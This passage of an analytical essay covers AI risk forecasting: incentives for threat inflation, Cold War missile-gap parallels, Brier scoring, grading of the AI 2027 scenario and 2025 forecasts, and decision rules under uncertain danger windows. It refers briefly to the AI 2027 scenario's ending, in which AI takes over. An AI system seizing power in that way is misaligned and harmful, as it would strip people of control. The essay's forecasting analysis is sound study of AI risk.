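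A small number of companies and investors profit from building AI, while everyone would bear the harm from an accident. By the Cato chapter's argument about concentrated interests, this should make it easier to organise people who understate the risks of AI and overstate the threat from China, since both help the companies build faster with less regulation. OpenAI's suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

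But companies also gain from exaggerating how soon their technology will be powerful, because investors pay for that promise. Campaigners have interests too, since organisations that study catastrophic risk raise money and hire staff more easily when people take the danger seriously. Transformer, which is critical of the talk of a race, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports work on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. Because every side has a financial interest, motives can't decide the question.

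The record of recent forecasts is more useful, and it mostly counts against the charge that forecasters exaggerate how soon capabilities will arrive. Progress in both 2022 and 2026 was faster than Lifland expected, although progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* depicted. But a forecaster who underestimates AI's abilities can still overestimate its dangers, for example if a model arrives earlier than predicted but does what people ask.

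### Launchers and laboratories

American analysts could settle the missile gap dispute because missile bases are large and fixed, and the Soviet government could not choose what the satellites photographed.

The nearest equivalents in AI are data centres and chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more computers and cannot be seen from above. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model it had developed with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Officials could just as easily overestimate a rival's progress. If China bought a large number of advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, American officials might mistake the purchase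 for a dash to superintelligence. The article was responding to a proposal that rival states should deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Under such a policy, either kind of mistake could be disastrous.

Public models offer better evidence because anyone can test them, but they show only the minimum a developer can do. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it has not released. American companies also hold back models, so the true gap between the two countries could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

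Singh concludes that outsiders cannot tell which country is ahead and must rely on figures from companies that stand to gain. That slightly overstates the problem, because METR is independent and its access to Anthropic was more like the inside information Oleg Penkovsky gave the CIA than like satellite photographs. But Anthropic permitted this access and could remove confidential evidence before publication. RAND in 1959 may be a better comparison, because its able and honest analysts relied on figures from an organisation with an interest in the answer. Unlike RAND, which didn't know what it was missing, METR saw the evidence, though its readers did not.

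More access would help, but measuring how much AI speeds up research would still be harder than counting missile launchers, because there is no agreed unit for the speedup. Anthropic's own employees disagreed about how large it was, even though they had full access.

### Evidence of honest alarm

Some of the best evidence of threat inflation comes from comparing what people say in public with what they say in private. In Kaufmann's account, American officials sounded more certain about Iraq in public than their own intelligence justified. Anthropic did roughly the reverse on the speed of its research: its private report allowed for a larger speed-up than its public statement of August 2026 did. Someone inflating a threat would not do this, but the example covers only one question at one company and gives no assurance about other warnings.

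A story about OpenAI looks worse, if it is accurate. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Another way to test for a double standard is to see whether people worry less when the news is reassuring. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later, even though critics were already calling them alarmist and the change was bound to attract headlines. Someone applying a double standard would have found a reason to keep the earlier dates. By the same test, sceptics who thought in 2025 that AI agents were nearly useless should have changed their minds when the agents improved.

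Making a sacrifice because of a warning shows sincerity, but it is weak evidence that the warning is accurate. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of training time on its next model, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech. But the analysts at RAND in the late 1950s were also sincere, and the missile gap they feared did not exist. Ellsberg recalls that he and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

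An honest alarm can be tested for accuracy only if its supporters name in advance an observation that would make them less worried. In the missile dispute of 1961, the Army and Navy met this standard much better than the Air Force did. People who expect a SAR in 2027 could similarly state, for example, how fast they expect research inside the leading companies to be moving by next summer, and how much later they would move their dates if it were slower. Those who think the danger is exaggerated could say what speed would worry them. Someone without a stake in the answer would then need to see the measurements, including those that the companies now remove.

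## Scoring and using danger-window forecasts

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what probability the forecaster gave and whether the event happened. Both are now known for many forecasts of AI's abilities, but seldom for forecasts of when AI will be most dangerous. Even a clearly stated forecast of peak danger could take decades to test.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

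The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell wet days from dry ones:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. A well-calibrated rival who says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest scores 0.12.

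Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or playing down what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 20% likely expects a score, where lower is better, of 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.20 if she reports 1%, and 0.25 if she reports 50%. But this advantage only shows up over many forecasts, and danger windows are rare.

### Eleven quiet windows

Suppose Alice thinks each danger window carries a 20% chance of disaster, and Bob thinks it carries a 1% chance. A window passes without a disaster. Bob thought that was 99% likely and Alice thought it was 80% likely, so the quiet window favours Bob by 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. If the windows are independent, the evidence builds up slowly:

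| Quiet windows in a row | Odds in favour of Bob | Chance of this if Alice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.9 to 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 2.9 to 1 | 33% |
| 11 | 10 to 1 | 9% |

Someone who thought Alice and Bob equally likely to be right should be only 55% confident in Bob after one quiet window. It would take about eleven quiet windows to reach odds of ten to one in Bob's favour. If each window lasts three years, that is 33 years of danger, plus the time between windows. A single disaster would multiply the odds in Alice's favour by 20, enough to cancel about 14 quiet windows.

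The Brier score for a single window is misleading here. Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance of disaster and Bob gives 1%. If no disaster occurs, Alice scores 0.04 and Bob scores 0.0001, where lower is better. Bob looks far more accurate, but there would be no disaster four times out of five even if Alice were right. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody would survive it to score the forecasts, so any score that could be recorded would favor Bob.

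The three best-known American danger windows, around 1954, 1961 and the early 1980s, passed without a nuclear war. On these numbers, that favours Bob by at most 1.9 to 1. The evidence is actually weaker, because two of the windows didn't open on time. The Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, so we can learn little from the peace of that year about how dangerous a real missile gap would have been.

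### Forecasts that prevent themselves

Some forecasters hope to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues urged the industry to pause in the same article in which they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. If companies pause and no SAR arrives, the forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without the pause. The same may be true of NSC 68's forecast for 1954. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI development depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, so he rejects the idea that it is fixed, like the odds in a roll of the dice. If he is right, any forecast of the risk includes a forecast of those choices.

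The usual solution is to make the forecast conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their forecast shouldn't count as a failure if one occurs. But they did not define "substantial". A one-year pause would clearly void the forecast, while Anthropic's short delay to pretraining its next model would be a poor excuse for a missed date. Somebody should set the threshold between them before anyone knows whom it will favor.

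Even a clear condition can distort a forecaster's record. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that without a slowdown the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 80% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. The overall chance without a slowdown is then 50%. Now suppose companies are frightened into slowing down in half of the fast cases and in none of the slow ones. Of the remaining cases, a third are fast and two-thirds are slow, so a SAR arrives in only 40% of them. A forecaster who said 50% would seem to have overestimated the risk, although she was right about what would happen if no companies slowed down.

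Better forecasters may not remove this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, which makes good forecasts much cheaper. The first open challenge it lists is whether these systems can also handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one of the possible conditions occurs, so a forecaster gets no feedback on what they predicted for the others.

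### The forecasts for 2025

The largest set of short-term AI forecasts with known outcomes comes from an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were mostly junior and worried about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

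Some of them also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
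| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue and public concern together, only 65% did. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because hundreds of people answered each question but each question has only one outcome.

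The forecasters were wrong about Cybench partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Many forecast revenue by extending a trend of doubling or tripling each year. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

FrontierMath is a rare case where forecasters' reaction to a surprise can be compared with the outcome. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before o3's score and about 10% above it afterwards. The forecasters overreacted slightly, but they were more accurate than if they had ignored the news.

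The forecasters did worse on risk. OpenAI used to rate its models' risk in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions can't establish much about anyone's skill, but the weapons forecast missed because many people argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and overlooked that it could also reach the higher rating by helping people with little training create known ones. OpenAI abolished the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

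People who expected advanced AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores therefore don't help much in choosing between a danger date of 2027 and one of 2040, since people can agree about the scores but disagree about how much the benchmarks matter.

### Who was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, predicted some of the slowest progress, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done pretty well by expecting whatever these leaders predicted within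 six months to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters greatly underestimated AI revenue and progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

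Todd's ranking covers a single period in which progress was fast, so anyone who tended to expect fast progress would have done well, whether from insight or temperament. The errors also share a cause, since the same models exceeded most of the forecasts. If progress had stalled, company leaders might have come last. His review is good evidence that recent forecasts were too cautious, but weaker evidence that the same people will forecast the next 18 months best.

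Fast progress can also make AI capabilities harder to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task, in human working hours, that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. But METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true figure could have been below, inside or above her predicted range.

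### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If something predicted to take two months takes six, reality is moving at a third of the predicted speed. That is roughly what happened with OpenAI's valuation, which reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

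In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again in August, they put it at 70–90%. The choice of average matters as much as the new data did. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and the median prediction would have given 84%. The group thought those figures less informative, but it was grading its own work. It also found that AI's coding ability was advancing at 104% of the pace in its original model, or 66% of the pace on a graph it had published by mistake.

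Todd points out that even at 70%, the scenario has been one of the more accurate forecasts. He adds that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. None of these grades covers the takeover at the end of the story, and agreement on revenue is almost no evidence of whether that will happen.

### A test due in July 2027

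In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in late 2025, gave this about a 6% chance of coming true. To make the forecast testable, he argued that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all of the following without human help: AI research, the remote part of research in most other fields, and most remote office work. He counts the forecast as failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

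Anthropic never gave a probability, and its wording varied. A blog post said "we expect", while the formal submission said such systems "could emerge". Greenblatt assumed that the company meant about 50%. On that assumption the result will be informative, but not equally so in both directions:

| Result | Brier score for 50% | Brier score for 6% | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives in time | 0.25 | 0.88 | Anthropic, by 8.3 to 1 |
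| It doesn't | 0.25 | 0.004 | Greenblatt, by 1.9 to 1 |

If the date passes without the forecast coming true, critics will probably treat the miss as proof that Anthropic's forecasts are worthless. It would be about as strong evidence of that as three danger windows passing without a disaster.

Greenblatt tried to create earlier tests by working backwards. He estimated that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to be making research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. He wrote in advance that he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15% if the June figure came true and AI could usually complete tasks that took engineers several weeks.

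The measurements were too poor to settle whether progress matched Greenblatt's schedule. The fourfold speed-up in coding that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 was well ahead of it. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI research work as a whole, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, was behind it. The two figures measure different things, which shows that a test needs an agreed way to measure the result as well as a number.

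Both sides have since revised the 2025 views that the July 2027 test will score. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt roughly doubled his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He said his mistake had been to expect AI to handle software tasks only about four times as long as those in METR's tests when it could easily check its own work. The true factor seemed to be around 20. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if the trend in AI's abilities continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

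Anthropic also partly controls the result. If it slows down, as Amodei has urged AI companies to do, it could miss the date for that reason alone. It could also have a powerful system without releasing it, although Greenblatt expects outsiders would soon see strong evidence of one.

### Capability and harm

Almost all the forecasts scored so far are about capability or its commercial effects. Even OpenAI's risk ratings described what its models could help someone do, not what anyone had done. METR distinguished capability from risk when it reviewed Anthropic's models from July 2026. It thought they might have crossed the warning threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

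The overall risk in a danger forecast is the probability that the capability arrives multiplied by the probability that it then causes a disaster. Suppose Carol gives 90% to a SAR arriving by 2028 and a 2% chance of disaster if it does, while Dan gives 20% and 50%. Carol's overall risk is 1.8%, and Dan's is 10%. If a SAR arrives in 2027, Carol will have shown much better judgment about AI progress. But its arrival doesn't show which of them was right about what a SAR would do, so anyone who trusts Carol's 2% because of her record is treating skill at predicting AI progress as skill at predicting its effects.

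The Cold War agencies had the same problem. They could check their missile forecasts against photographs, but there were too few nuclear attacks to show how often a country with a lead would strike. The best substitute is to forecast lesser harms that happen often enough to be counted.

### A claim that can be scored

A danger-window forecast can be scored if it names the disaster, the signs that open and close the window, the hazard inside and outside it, the condition on which it depends, and the evidence that would move the date. Here is an example about cyberattacks, with invented numbers:

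| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Disaster | An AI-assisted attack cuts off electricity, water or hospital care for a million people for at least 24 hours |
| Opening sign | In a public test every six months, AI agents working alone break into at least half of 50 well-maintained model networks: 10% likely by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2028, 90% by the end of 2031 |
| Closing sign | The best agents available break into fewer than five of the networks in two tests running: 50% likely within three years of the opening |
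| Hazard | 8% a year inside the window, 2% a year outside |
| Condition | No major government bans the release of models that can pass the test |
| What would move the date | If agents break into more than 15 networks in mid-2027, the median moves six months earlier; if fewer than five, a year later |

The opening date would be scored first, since anyone could check the test results in mid-2027, mid-2028 and 2031. The rule about moving the date would also expose overreaction. If the agents broke into ten networks and the forecaster still moved the date by a year, she would have to explain what else had changed her mind.

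The hazard would remain hard to test. A three-year window carries a 22% chance of disaster at 8% a year and a 6% chance at 2% a year, so a quiet window would favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. Counting smaller attacks would help if the forecaster also predicted, for example, 12 attacks a year that each affected 100,000 people inside the window, and four a year outside it. If only four happened in the first year after the window opened, that would favour the lower rate by about 37 to 1, assuming the attacks were independent. That is more evidence than eleven quiet windows would provide, although small attacks may not have the same causes as large ones.

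The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues has three of the items on this list, an opening sign, a year and a condition, but lacks a closing sign and a hazard rate. The opening sign is also hard to observe, because a company would have to prefer its AI to a team of the world's best researchers, and no company is likely to face that choice. Someone would have to infer the answer from internal evidence of the kind that METR saw and Anthropic mostly removed from the published report. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is plausible, but outsiders can't check the score without them.

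### When to act

People have to make decisions long before the scores are in. A simple rule is to adopt a measure when:

probability of disaster × loss the measure would avoid > cost of the measure

Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion and better security would prevent $100 billion of that. Alice, who thinks the disaster has a 20% chance of happening, should be willing to pay up to $20 billion for the security. Bob, who thinks the chance is 1%, should pay up to $1 billion. If the security costs $500 million, both should buy it, and at $50 billion neither should. Their disagreement matters only if the price is between $1 billion and $20 billion. Many arguments about danger dates are unnecessary because both sides should make the same choice at the price of the measure under discussion.

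The rule is easy to abuse. If someone makes the loss large enough, such as the whole future of humanity, even a tiny probability seems to justify any sacrifice. Anyone proposing a measure therefore needs evidence that it would work, not just that the disaster would be terrible. The calculation must also include any danger the measure creates. For example, slowing AI development might use up a lead over a less careful rival.

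### One year or any year

An uncertain date makes the decision harder. Imagine that a two-year period of danger will begin in 2027, 2029 or 2032, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Whenever it begins, it carries a 10% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion. A government can spend $10 billion on either of two plans. The "2029 plan" increases protection until 2029, the most likely year, and then reduces it. The "steady plan" gives moderate protection throughout, much as Eisenhower preferred to plan for the "long haul" rather than for a crisis year.

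| Danger begins | Chance | Loss avoided by the 2029 plan | Loss avoided by the steady plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 2029 | 50% | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| 2032 | 25% | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Average | – | $35 billion | $40 billion |

After costs, the steady plan is worth $30 billion and the 2029 plan $25 billion, even though 2029 is the most likely year. The 2029 plan is better only if the government is more than 60% sure of that date. In the August forecasts for an Automated Coder, Lifland's 10–90% range was 43 years wide, so he could not have been nearly that sure of any two-year period. Kokotajlo's was just over three years wide, so someone who shared his view might reasonably have based a plan on 2027 and 2028. A forecast's spread can matter more to a planner than its median.

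A government could instead pay $4 billion now for preparations and another $8 billion when it sees a warning sign. Suppose this avoids $20 billion of losses if the danger comes in 2027, when there is too little time to respond, and $55 billion if it comes later. The plan avoids about $46 billion of losses on average and costs $12 billion, so its net benefit is about $34 billion, more than that of the steady plan.

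The plan depends on seeing the sign in time. If the sign never appears, the preparations alone avoid $20 billion and the plan is worth only $16 billion. Waiting for a sign therefore beats the steady plan only if the chance of seeing it in time is above about 77%.

Planners can easily overestimate how much time a warning sign will give them. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt's medians for two milestones were about three and a half years apart. The earlier milestone was the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and the later was TED-AI. But if the earlier one arrived before 2035, he expected the gap to be only about 1.75 years. Someone who subtracted one median from the other would expect about twice that much time to prepare. The two figures differ because each milestone might take a very long time, which pushes the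 later median further out, and because if the first arrives early, the second will probably follow quickly. The public may also learn of a sign late. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a warning threshold.
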